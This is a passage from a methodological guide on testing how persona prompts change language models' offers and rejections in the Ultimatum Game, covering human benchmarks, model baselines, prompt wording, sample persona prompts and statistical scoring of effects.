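Fehr and Schmidt's own theory rules out the fair persona that tolerates unfairness, because it assumes that α is at least as large as β. A player who shares equally out of preference has β above 0.5, so α must also be above 0.5. This puts the minimum acceptable offer above 25%, so the player would always reject €8.

But that is an assumption about people, not part of what "fair" means. A prompt such as "You value fairness" might describe someone who never takes more than half, someone who refuses to let others take more than half, or both. Only someone who refuses to let others take more than half would have to reject a low offer.

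Evidence from people gives some reason to treat altruism and willingness to reject unfair offers separately. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) gave the Ultimatum Game to adults who had behaved with extraordinary altruism in real life. They rejected unfair offers no more often than ordinary participants did, although they should have if rejection were a form of altruism. A questionnaire measure of altruism did predict rejection, but the two groups had similar scores on it. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2012) also disputes that rewarding kindness and punishing unfairness come from a single preference for fairness.

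Researchers also disagree about whether rejections come from stable preferences. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) contrasts two explanations. People may reject because they want to punish bad behaviour or prefer an equal outcome, or because anger overrides their self-interest. The formulas above cover only preferences, so they don't predict how a persona described as calm or hot-tempered should respond. A tester who uses such a persona needs another basis for deciding that.

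A tester can remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence such as "You refuse offers that you consider unfair" to the prompt. But this nearly gives the model the answer, so the test reveals less about whether the model can work out a choice from a character.

### What people with high Dark Factor scores do

The formulas show what a character implies, but people with that character may behave differently. *Toward a (more) parsimonious account* (Hilbig and Thielmann, 2025) compared personality with choices in ten studies covering eight games. Its main measure was the Dark Factor (D), which Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler introduced in 2018 as the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. D is the tendency to pursue one's own gain while accepting or even seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

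Participants rated 70 statements, such as "My own pleasure is all that matters", then completed a 28-item questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism, and finally made a choice in a single game. Proposers in the Ultimatum Game imagined having €40 and chose between an equal split and keeping €32. Responders imagined that someone had kept €32 and offered them €8.

Ferraz and colleagues used the same game and reanalysed the human data. They found that 81% of 2,079 proposers offered half and 81% of 2,087 responders accepted €8. People with higher D scores made fewer fair offers and rejected more often. For each standard deviation increase in D, the odds of a fair offer were multiplied by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.57) and the odds of acceptance by 0.40 (0.35 to 0.45).

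If we take the overall rates as the baseline, someone one standard deviation higher on D would have about a 68% chance of offering half, down from 81%, and about a 63% chance of accepting €8, also down from 81%.

High-D people therefore look more spiteful than selfish in the table of predictions. This fits the definition of D, which includes a willingness to harm others as well as a desire for gain. A persona prompt based on D should make the model reject more offers if it is to behave like these people, whereas a prompt that mentions only money should not.

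The direction of D's effect is easy to get wrong because Hilbig and Thielmann coded acceptance as the prosocial choice. Accepting gives the proposer €32, but a greedy responder who accepts for the sake of €8 also counts as prosocial. Ferraz and colleagues at one point describe the odds ratio of 0.40 as higher acceptance among high-D people, but their analysis later in the paper shows human acceptance falling as D rises. They also predicted that more selfish personas would accept unfair offers more often. The human benchmark does not support that prediction, though it would have been sensible for a purely greedy persona.

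Hilbig and Thielmann's results have several limits. All the choices were hypothetical, which may have encouraged people to give socially desirable answers. Hilbig and Thielmann cite evidence that dark traits have larger effects in hypothetical games than in games for real money. Participants were visitors to a website offering free feedback on their D score, who then volunteered to answer a few extra questions without pay. They were younger than the general population, and all took part in German. They chose just after rating 98 statements about themselves, which may have led some to act in line with their ratings.

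The studies were not preregistered, although Ferraz and colleagues say they were. Hilbig and Thielmann did fix the design, exclusion rules and method before the first study.

Two of these limits matter less for comparison with a language model, because the model also plays for imaginary money and its persona prompt also describes a character immediately before the choice. The results are a reasonable benchmark for a model given a persona, but weaker evidence of what selfish people do with real money.

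### Greed and retaliation

Earlier studies had found no reliable link between dark traits and what responders did. Hilbig and Thielmann argue that greed and retaliation pull responders in opposite directions. Someone who is greedy and vengeful wants the €8 but also wants to punish the proposer. If dark traits strengthen both motives, their effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though both motives affect the choice.

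To separate the motives, they used the Uncostly Retaliation Game, which Hilbig and colleagues introduced in 2016. The proposer has divided €40 into €30 for themselves and €10 for the responder. The responder can reduce the proposer's €30 to €20, €10 or nothing, and the money taken disappears. The responder keeps the €10 whatever they choose, so greed gives them no reason to choose one option over another.

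In this game 71% of participants left the proposer's money alone. The second most popular choice, made by 16%, was to take €20, which left both players with €10. Hilbig and Thielmann also ran a version with only two options, leaving the proposer everything or nothing. In both versions, people with higher D scores were less likely to leave the money alone. Greed cannot explain that result, which supports the view that D includes a readiness to harm. But the proposer had always made an unequal split, so the results do not show whether high-D people were punishing unfairness or would have taken money from anyone.

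The version with four options could help test language models because it separates the fair and spiteful personas, which look identical as responders in the Ultimatum Game. According to Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who dislikes being either behind or ahead should reduce the proposer to €10. A spiteful player should take everything, and a generous one should take nothing. The formula makes no prediction for a selfish player, who has no reason to prefer any option. The version with two options is less useful because a player who dislikes inequality and a spiteful player would both take the full €30.

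D strongly predicted rejection in Hilbig and Thielmann's Ultimatum Game, which is puzzling if greed and retaliation cancel out. One possible reason is that the €8 was imaginary. Rejecting it cost participants nothing, so greed gave them little reason not to punish the proposer. A model also plays for imaginary money, but its prompt describes the €8 as real, and we don't know how much that description affects its choices.

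### How weakly personality predicts human choices

D is unusual in predicting both roles well. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 traits in six economic games, including the Ultimatum Game. Across all games, the traits' average correlations with prosocial behaviour ranged from −.18 to .26.

The supplemental materials to *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* give separate figures for each role, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. A positive number means that people with more of the trait gave more as dictators, offered more as proposers or accepted more as responders.

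| Trait | Dictator | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social value orientation | .32 | .24 | −.03 |
| Honesty-humility | .26 | .09 | .02 |
| Inequity aversion | .22 | .13 | .01 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | .11 | .06 | .12 |
| Forgiveness | .16 | .04 | .09 |
| Machiavellianism | −.20 | −.04 | −.02 |
| Narcissism | −.16 | −.11 | .00 |
| Psychopathy | −.19 | −.05 | −.04 |

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide money or points, so it correlates with offers partly because the two tasks are similar. Even so, a correlation of .24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in offers. Honesty-humility and this version of agreeableness come from HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality. Honesty-humility covers a reluctance to exploit others, and agreeableness includes patience and forgiveness.

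Every trait except agreeableness correlates most strongly with behaviour in the Dictator Game. The links are weaker when the responder can reject the offer, as expected if selfish proposers offer more to avoid losing everything. Among responders, only agreeableness and forgiveness have correlations in the table that differ clearly from zero, and both are small.

The figures for inequity aversion do not fit Fehr and Schmidt's theory well. People who scored higher on it offered more, but they were no more likely to reject offers. The questionnaires and tasks behind these scores may mostly measure discomfort at having more than others, which affects offers but not rejections. The results give a tester little reason to expect a persona described only as fair to reject €8.

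Thielmann and colleagues explain such differences by arguing that a trait can influence a choice only if the game lets people express it through that choice, and that it has no clear effect if it favours both options. They predicted, for example, that narcissism would show no link with responders' choices, because wanting more money favours acceptance while wanting more than the other player favours rejection. The correlation was zero, as predicted. They also predicted that greed would lower offers and increase acceptance, but too few studies had measured greed in the Ultimatum Game to check. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (2024), a later preregistered test of the same general approach, had mixed results, with relatively weak evidence for traits that concern how people respond to others' behaviour.

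People choose fairly consistently despite the low correlations. Thielmann and colleagues cite studies in which people's behaviour in the same game on two occasions correlated at about .70 to .80. General questionnaires capture little of what makes people consistent. Calvillo and Burgeno also asked their first group of students how much they relied on logic and intuition, and the answers did not predict who accepted the $2. Scores on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers did predict acceptance, but the correlation was only .15.

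These figures are a fair guide to how strongly a language model's traits and choices should correlate if the model is to resemble people. It would be unreasonable to fault a model because its honesty-humility score fails to predict rejections, when the same score predicts almost nothing about human responders. But a persona prompt is a stronger intervention than a trait score. The human studies compare ordinary participants, most of whom are near the middle of the scale, while a tester can tell a model to be ruthless on one run and selfless on the next. Testers should therefore expect an effect on offers much larger than the human correlations, and a weak effect on rejections is a failure only if the prompt described someone who would reject.

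## Writing the prompts and measuring the model without a persona

Suppose a model told to be selfish offers €12 out of €40. The persona may have lowered or raised that offer, depending on what the model offers without a persona. This baseline differs greatly between models, so a tester measures it first. The wording of the game has to stay the same with and without the persona, because models also react to wording.

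### Offers and minimums without a persona

In a February 2026 working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI), Araujo and Uhlig tested six models on the ultimatum game without assigning them a persona. The sum to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. In half of the prompts the model played for itself, and in the other half it advised a human user. The other player was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination at least 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and asked for offers and minimum acceptable offers in separate prompts.

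| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

The average offers range from 8% to 68%, compared with 26% to 58% among the human groups that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", which they name after the logical character in *Star Trek*, proposers keep nearly everything and responders accept almost any amount. In "human mode", proposers share more evenly and responders turn down low offers. In "altruistic mode", proposers give away well over half.

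A single model can move between these patterns when the prompt changes. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% is close to the human average, but it combines two very different kinds of offer. For a sum of $10, the paper's regression estimates that Llama offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a user.

Offers also depended on the sum and the other player. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered offers by between 5 and 13 percentage points in four models, raised Gemma's by 6 points and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. The Becker Friedman Institute's plain-language summary describes models as more selfish when larger amounts are involved, which is true of four of the six. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less.

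Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much income proposers gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25% and rejects anything lower, so the most a proposer can earn from $10 is $7.50. Offering $5 gives up a third of that, and offering $1 gives up all of it because the offer is rejected. For an AI responder, they replaced the 25% threshold with the average minimum offer that the same model had set. Llama 3.3, playing for itself, gave up about 96% of the possible income because it handed nearly everything to the other player. Models often offered more than was needed for acceptance, and many of their written reasons mentioned the risk of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that models offer more than they need to because they are trained to be helpful and polite, but did not test this.

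Some of the lost income instead comes from offers that are too low. When GPT-5 mini played for itself against people, it offered them only about 18% on average and gave up 60% of the income it could have earned. The sharp cut-off at 25% may also make generosity look more expensive than it is. Against Cameron's Indonesian responders, an equal split earned almost as much as the best possible offer.

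### Baselines for other models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. When the prompt gave only a neutral description of the player, seven models offered between 47% and 51%, three offered 20% to 22%, one offered 40% and one offered 60%.

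*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including larger commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the pot in the Ultimatum Game, and OpenAI's newest offered less. These figures can't serve as a baseline for one-shot play because they come from a few repeated games. Each game lasted ten rounds with the full history in the prompt, and the largest models played each preprogrammed opponent only once.

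Affonso's results are a reason to measure the baseline again for every new version of a model. Affonso also ran ten cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, while cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models.

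The baseline also shows how much room a persona has to change the model's answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for their minimum acceptable offer out of $100, and GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. A selfish responder should give the same answer, so a selfish prompt could work perfectly on this model and show no effect. To test whether a persona can change GPT-4o's minimum, the tester would need a character who should refuse low offers, such as a spiteful one.

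### What counts as no persona

The simplest baseline is the game text with nothing before it. But many models normally run with a system prompt, which is text that a developer puts before the conversation. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight system prompts on eight models in the Dictator Game. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long prompt that DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. A tester who types the game into a company's chat website may therefore also be measuring the effect of the company's system prompt. Affonso avoided this problem by using the models' programming interfaces with no system prompt.

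Another possibility is a neutral persona. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares its fairness-focused agents with agents that have only a name and an identification number. There is a good argument for running both kinds of baseline, because "You are a selfish person" makes the player both selfish and a person instead of an AI. In the Chicago results, Llama 3.3's offer changed by about 70 points depending on whether the money belonged to the model or to a human user, with no mention of selfishness. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which "male" and "female" personas could both move a model's answers in the same direction, compared with no persona, which suggests that having any human identity was part of the cause.

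A neutral prompt such as "You are a person" separates the effect of adding a persona from the effect of making it selfish. If the model offers 50% with no persona, 42% as a person and 30% as a selfish person, selfishness accounts for 12 points of the 20-point drop.

### Traits, demographic descriptions and rules

A persona prompt can describe a character by a trait ("You are selfish"), by demographic facts ("You are a 45-year-old accountant") or by a rule ("Reject any offer below 30%").

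Traits are the most useful for this test because they imply choices without naming them. They can also have large effects on choices. When Bin Tareaf gave models a self-interested persona in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of them, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, went from always cooperating to never cooperating. But some traits, such as "fair", are too vague to imply what a responder should do.

Demographic descriptions seldom imply a particular choice, so a tester can see whether they change the answer but usually can't tell whether the new answer fits the persona. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas based on gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. In the responder's role, 29 of 56 comparisons with the baseline showed a statistically significant change, more than in any other role or game they tested. Occupations had an effect more often than the other descriptions.

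The count need not contradict the finding that personas move rejections only weakly, because it records how often an answer changed detectably, not how far or in which direction. If a model gives $1 every time without a persona, a persona that moves the average by only a few dollars will produce a significant change. Their models also gave a minimum acceptable offer, while those of Ferraz and colleagues accepted or rejected a single offer of €8.

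*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) examined whether models assigned detailed human identities give money as humans do. Ma gave ten models randomly generated profiles covering age, gender, education, income, race, occupation and other details, including one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Each model played 10,000 rounds of a Dictator Game. In the instructions, Ma also varied the sum, how well the players knew each other and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

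Most models' choices clustered at giving nothing and giving half. People also choose those two amounts often, but the human results Ma used for comparison spread over the whole range, and about 5% of people gave everything. The effects of the profiles also did not consistently follow human patterns. Higher household income went with more giving in the Gemma and Llama models and less in the Phi and Qwen models. GPT-4o did not match the human pattern on any of the demographic variables in the main comparison.

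Ma's result is good evidence against assuming that a realistic biography produces realistic behaviour. It is weaker evidence about traits such as selfishness, because Myers-Briggs types don't describe how much someone cares about how much money other people get. Every run also used a persona, so the experiment compares personas with one another and doesn't show how any of them changed the model's baseline behaviour.

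An explicit rule such as "Reject any offer below 30%" can't test whether a persona predicts a choice, because the model doesn't have to infer anything from the character. The rule is still a useful check that the model can read the game correctly and apply a percentage. If a model given this rule accepts €8 out of €40, it has failed at one of these, and its choices under a trait persona will be hard to interpret.

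### Two options or a free amount

A tester who wants to use Hilbig and Thielmann's data on human proposers has to give the model the same two options, €8 and €20. Letting the model offer any amount gives more information, because it can show whether a persona lowers the offer from €20 to, say, €16. It also avoids suggesting to the model that €8 is a normal offer.

Wang and colleagues compared free answers with a list of 21 choices covering the same range, in steps of $5 for the Ultimatum Game. The list significantly changed the models' choices in 11 of 20 comparisons across four games. The researchers recommend free answers unless the task requires a list.

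*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI (2026)* and *BehaviorBench (2026)* share one free-amount question, which asks how much of $100 the proposer would like to give and tells the model to put the figure in square brackets. Using the same wording makes results easier to compare between papers. The disadvantage for persona tests is that the question calls the players "Proposer" and "Responder", and *BehaviorBench* adds "You are a player who is playing an economics game." Both hints might lead a model to repeat what it has read about experiments. They are easy to leave out, but hiding the game more thoroughly requires a different story.

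### One offer, several offers or a minimum

For the responder, a single offer of €8 is enough to compare a model with the human data from Hilbig and Thielmann. But if the baseline model always accepts €8, adding a persona that should also accept it can't raise the acceptance rate.

A minimum acceptable offer is useful only if the model would act on the number it gives. The tester can check this directly with a sweep, which presents a series of different offers. Bin Tareaf presented nine offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, each in 20 games. Some models had a recognisable threshold, which was 25 points for Qwen3-14B, 33 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Mistral. But Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, and Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly all of them, including equal splits. If asked for a minimum, these three models would still have had to name a number.

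A sweep of nine offers with 20 runs each takes 180 runs for each combination of persona and wording. Testing takes fewer runs if the full sweep is run only on the baseline and the personas are tested mainly on the offers that the baseline model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. An equal split is also worth including, because a persona that makes the model refuse half the money has probably confused it, unless the character is extremely spiteful.

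### Separate conversations and written reasoning

In the human experiments, different people usually play proposer and responder. A model should likewise play each role in a separate conversation. If it plays both in the same conversation and offers €20 as proposer, that offer is still in the text when it considers an offer of €8 as responder, and it may refuse the €8 to stay consistent with its earlier offer.

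Each offer in a sweep needs its own conversation for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that small models choose less consistently when given many decisions at once. They asked models to make 25 spending decisions and scored how well the choices fitted a single set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. When they put all 25 decisions in one prompt instead of a series of prompts, Qwen's score for decisions about risk fell from 0.98 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.95 to 0.84. The scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely changed.

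The tester also has to decide whether to have the model explain its answer. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. The BFI study had the model give its reasons first. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* allows the model to reply only with a whole number.

Whether the model reasons before answering can matter as much as the persona. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma. The effect may be smaller in the Ultimatum Game, but this result is large enough to justify running a persona test both with and without reasoning. Reasoning first lets the model work out what the character would do, while a bare answer shows what it does without that help. Some models always reason before replying, so their baseline has to include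 reasoning too. In either format, the model's explanation is poor evidence of why it made its choice, because models can write a convincing reason for almost any answer.

### Order, temperature and wording

In the prisoner's dilemma that Bin Tareaf used, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40, even though the swap added no information about the game. A tester can cancel out this kind of bias by putting "accept" first in half the runs and "reject" first in the rest. Affonso randomised the order and also labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, in case a model favours a particular word.

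Evidence on temperature is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that settings between 0 and 1 did not affect the consistency of spending decisions, and they recommend the provider's default. Ma found that a higher temperature was associated with more giving in Llama models and less in GPT-4o. The default is a reasonable choice, as long as the baseline and persona runs both use it.

Differences in wording are harder to deal with because there is no default wording. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the Dictator Game and ran each ten times. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an equal split, while Gemini 2.0 Flash varied widely and gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". Each model also converted its own written answers into numbers, so some of the variation could come from misreading.

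Similar changes can affect offers in the Ultimatum Game. In Bin Tareaf's results, changes that kept the information the same, such as a different prompt layout, moved the average offers of two small Qwen3 models by almost half the sum being split. These figures are rough because they come from only two sets of 50 games per change.

Running one wording 1,000 times gives a precise result, but only for that wording. Running ten wordings 100 times each takes the same number of runs and shows whether the result depends on the phrasing. Each wording needs its own baseline without the persona. Suppose a model offers 20% under wording A and 45% under wording B, and a selfish persona lowers both offers by 10 percentage points. A tester who compared the baseline from A with the persona runs from B would see the offer rise from 20% to 35% and wrongly conclude that the selfish persona made the model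 more generous.

The persona text also needs several versions. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, presenting a persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to a shared fund by 21 points.

### A pair of prompts

The following prompts test a selfish persona. The proposer can offer any amount, and the responder accepts or rejects a single offer. Each prompt belongs in a separate conversation.

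The proposer's prompt:

> You are a selfish person. You look after your own interests and give little thought to how things turn out for other people. You and a stranger can divide €40. You decide how much to offer them, and they accept or reject your offer. If they accept, they receive the amount you offered and you receive the rest. If they reject it, neither of you receives anything. You will do this only once, and the two of you will have no contact afterwards. How many euros do you offer? Answer with a whole number from 0 to 40 and nothing else.

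The responder's prompt:

> You are a selfish person. You look after your own interests and give little thought to how things turn out for other people.
>
> You and a stranger can divide €40. The other person decides how much to offer you, and you accept or reject the offer. If you accept, you receive the amount they offered and they receive the rest. If you reject, neither of you receives anything. You will do this only once, and the two of you will have no contact afterwards.
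>
> The other person offers you €8 and would keep €32. Do you accept or reject? Answer with one word, "accept" or "reject", and nothing else.

The tester deletes the first paragraph of each prompt for the no-persona baseline and replaces it with "You are a person" for the neutral control. The tester also varies the figures €8 and €32 in a sweep, and in half of the responder runs reverses the order of "accept" and "reject" wherever the two words appear together.

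The persona text is identical in both roles, so any difference between the roles comes from the game. The text describes someone who is indifferent to other people but not spiteful, so the responder should accept the offer. Interpreting the offer also requires knowing how likely the proposer thinks rejection is, which is measured in separate runs.

Testers should also check that the model understands the payoffs. Ma required models to calculate what both players would receive and analysed only the runs in which they did so correctly. Llama 3.1 70B was correct in 96% of its usable answers and Qwen2.5-7B in 5%. The task was harder than the one here because both players had starting sums and money could be taken. A separate question such as "If you reject the offer, how much does each person receive?" would identify models that can't follow the rules. Testers should also report how many answers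 they discarded, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because a model might refuse to play a selfish character more often than a fair one.

### Words that give away the answer

Small additions can turn the same persona into an instruction. The words in bold do so here:

> You are a selfish person. You **keep as much of any sum as you can** and **take whatever people offer you**, because **something is better than nothing**.

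The first phrase tells the proposer to make a low offer, and the other two tell the responder to accept. A model that follows them has shown that it can carry out an order. A fair persona can have the same fault:

> You are a fair person. You **always share money equally** and **refuse anything less than a third**.

A simple check is to show the persona text to someone who has not seen the game. If that person can say how much the character would offer, or which offers it would refuse, the text contains the answer. Some texts will be borderline. For example, "You care only about money" makes the responder's choice easier to predict than "You are selfish" does, but the model still has to work out that rejecting the offer would cost it €8.

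The game text can also suggest an answer. Calling the €8 "unfair" or writing "only €8" encourages rejection. Telling proposers that a sensible responder accepts any positive amount, as Andersen and colleagues did in India, encourages low offers. Stating what each choice pays is acceptable because the payoffs are part of the game's rules.

A less obvious problem is a sentence such as "Your goal is to earn as much money as possible." Wang and colleagues suggest telling models to maximise their hypothetical payoffs, as a substitute for the real money paid to human participants. That may suit a study of economic reasoning, but in a persona test it adds a selfish goal to the baseline and conflicts with the fair persona. The tester could then no longer tell how much of the difference between the two came from the persona.

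## Scoring whether the persona predicted the choices

A tester can score a persona's effect by its direction, its size, how well the persona predicts individual choices, or how closely the choices match people's, and these scores can give different results.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model plays 200 trials in each role under a fair persona and 200 in each role under a selfish one. As proposer it offers either half the money or 20%, and as responder it receives an offer of 20%. The tester has written down two predictions. The selfish persona will make fewer equal offers. It will also accept more often, because the fair persona's prompt describes someone who resents unfair treatment.

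| | Equal offers | Acceptances of a 20% offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fair persona | 180 of 200 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Selfish persona | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Difference between personas | 60 points | 5 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 52 to 68 points | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 1.6 |
| Information about the choice | 0.30 bits | 0.004 bits |

### Direction and size

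Both rates moved in the predicted direction, so the persona passes in both roles if only direction counts. This is a weak test, because random variation moves a rate up as often as down, and a persona with no effect would pass about half the time. The test also doesn't work when the tester expects both personas to make the same choice.

The choices are still worth checking against the persona, because a persona can have the opposite of its intended effect. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, told the model Haiku to play safely when it could either capture an opponent's piece or move to safety. Haiku captured 88% of the time, up from 66% under a neutral prompt.

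*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) measures how consistently a persona moves different models' test scores in the same direction. This is separate from whether the tester's prediction was right, because the models could agree perfectly while all moving in the direction the tester did not predict.

The simplest measure of effect size is the difference in rates, which is 60 percentage points for offers and 5 for acceptances. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptances includes zero, so that difference could be due to chance. When the model can offer any amount, the tester can compare average offers instead, but averages don't show whether the spread of offers changed.

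Many papers report an odds ratio. The odds of an equal offer are 180 to 20, or 9, under the fair persona and 60 to 140, or about 0.43, under the selfish persona. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 21, but the fair persona is only three times as likely to offer half (90% against 30%). Odds ratios can also make small differences look large when a choice is nearly certain. Rates of 99.9% and 97.9% also have an odds ratio of about 21, although they are only 2 percentage points apart.

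### How well the persona predicts a choice

A more direct measure of prediction is how much more often someone guesses a choice correctly after learning the persona. In the example, 240 of the 400 offers were equal, so someone who always guesses "equal" is right 60% of the time. Someone who knows the persona can guess "equal" for the fair one and "20%" for the selfish one, and is right 80% of the time. For the responder, "accept" is the best guess under both personas, so the success rate is 87.5% with or without knowing the persona.

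Mutual information measures the same thing more finely, as a reduction in uncertainty. If a choice has probability *p*, the uncertainty about it in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. With 60% equal offers overall, the uncertainty about a single offer is 0.97 bits. Knowing that the persona was fair lowers it to 0.47 bits, and knowing that it was selfish lowers it to 0.88, an average of about 0.68. Knowing the persona therefore removes about 0.30 bits of uncertainty on average. With two equally common personas, the most it could remove is 1 bit, which would require one persona always to offer half and the other never to.

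For acceptances, the uncertainty falls only from 0.544 to 0.539 bits, a reduction of about 0.004 when calculated from the unrounded values. Even that may be noise, because an estimate of mutual information cannot be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero, by about 0.002 bits on average with 400 independent trials. The persona predicts this model's offers fairly well but barely helps predict whether the model will accept one.

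Some papers report the share of variance that the persona explains, which in this example is 37.5% for offers and 0.6% for acceptances. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses a related measure called the intraclass correlation:

variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance between repeated runs).

The score equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer for the same persona, and 0 if differences between personas add nothing to the variation between runs.

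None of these measures shows whether the choices differed in the expected direction. If the selfish persona made 180 equal offers and the fair one made 60, the mutual information would still be 0.30 bits, even though this is the opposite of what the personas would lead us to expect.

### Why distance from human data is a different score

In Hilbig and Thielmann's German data, 81% of proposers offered half. The invented fair persona's rate differs from that by 9 points and the selfish persona's by 51. The selfish persona scores badly because it did what its prompt described. A model that ignored both prompts and offered half 81% of the time would score perfectly.

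Ferraz and colleagues found that one score can improve while the other gets worse. When they rewrote their personas to spell out what each character would think of the payoffs, responders' choices followed the prompts more closely, but the acceptance rates of all five models they tested this way moved further from human rates.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates how many real people's answers a model's simulated answers can replace. This also measures human-likeness. A large number would mean that the model represents the surveyed population well, but it wouldn't show whether the model would follow a selfish persona.

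Human data can still supply a prediction. For example, the Dark Factor results predict how a persona based on that trait will choose. The tester can then score the direction and size of the persona's effect on the LLM's choices against that prediction.

Some scores measure distance from the researchers' expectations, although they are described as distance from human behaviour. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, calculate a "deviation score" for greedy, fair and selfless personas. They expect a fair proposer to offer 50%, a greedy one 30% or less, and a selfless one 70% or more. They chose these targets after reading the literature on human behaviour, but did not measure what greedy or selfless people offer.

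The choice of target can change the conclusion. Fair proposers had the lowest deviation of the three when the target was exactly 50%, but the highest when Yadav and colleagues accepted anything between 30% and 70% as fair. This is strange, because a wider target should be easier to hit, and it is a reason to publish the offers alongside any distance score.

### Why 200 runs are not 200 people

The intervals in the table assume that every trial is independent. In a human experiment, 200 responders would be different people with their own histories and attitudes, but here all 200 answers come from one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says that repeated answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from that model, but are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025)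 calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such answers as if they came from separate participants.

If the 200 trials consist of 10 wordings with 20 draws each, one wording may produce an acceptance nearly every time while another produces many rejections. More draws from the same wording mostly repeat what the tester already knows about that wording.

The intraclass correlation can measure this too, with wordings as the groups instead of personas. Call it ρ. With *m* draws per wording, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

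1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5 and *m* is 20, the design effect is 10.5. Dividing 200 by 10.5 gives an effective sample size of about 19. The estimated rates stay the same, but their standard errors are about 3.2 times as large.

In the example, this widens the interval for the difference in offers to between 35 and 85 points, so the persona still clearly affects offers. The interval for acceptances becomes −16 to 26 points, so the tester can no longer rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The tester can fairly report finding no clear effect on acceptance, but can't conclude that the persona has no effect on it.

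A correlation of 0.5 is at the low end of what Zhang and Martinez (2025) found in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the main part of their data, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten judgments as informative as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Choosing how to split money is a different task, so a tester has to estimate the correlation from the game itself.

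Extra draws soon stop helping, because each wording counts as at most 1/ρ independent trials, or two in this example. Ten wordings with 1,000 draws each would still count as only about 20 trials. Spreading the original 200 runs over 40 wordings, with five draws each, would raise the effective sample size to 67. That many wordings is feasible. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) has 40 alternative versions of each of its economic games, including the Ultimatum Game. ChatGPT wrote most of them, changing the story but not the payoffs.

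Testers can also gain precision by using the same wordings for both personas. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to personas. The tester calculates the difference between personas within each wording, then bases the standard error on those ten differences. If a wording raises acceptance equally under both personas, that effect cancels out. The confidence interval may then be much narrower than an effective sample size of 19 suggests.

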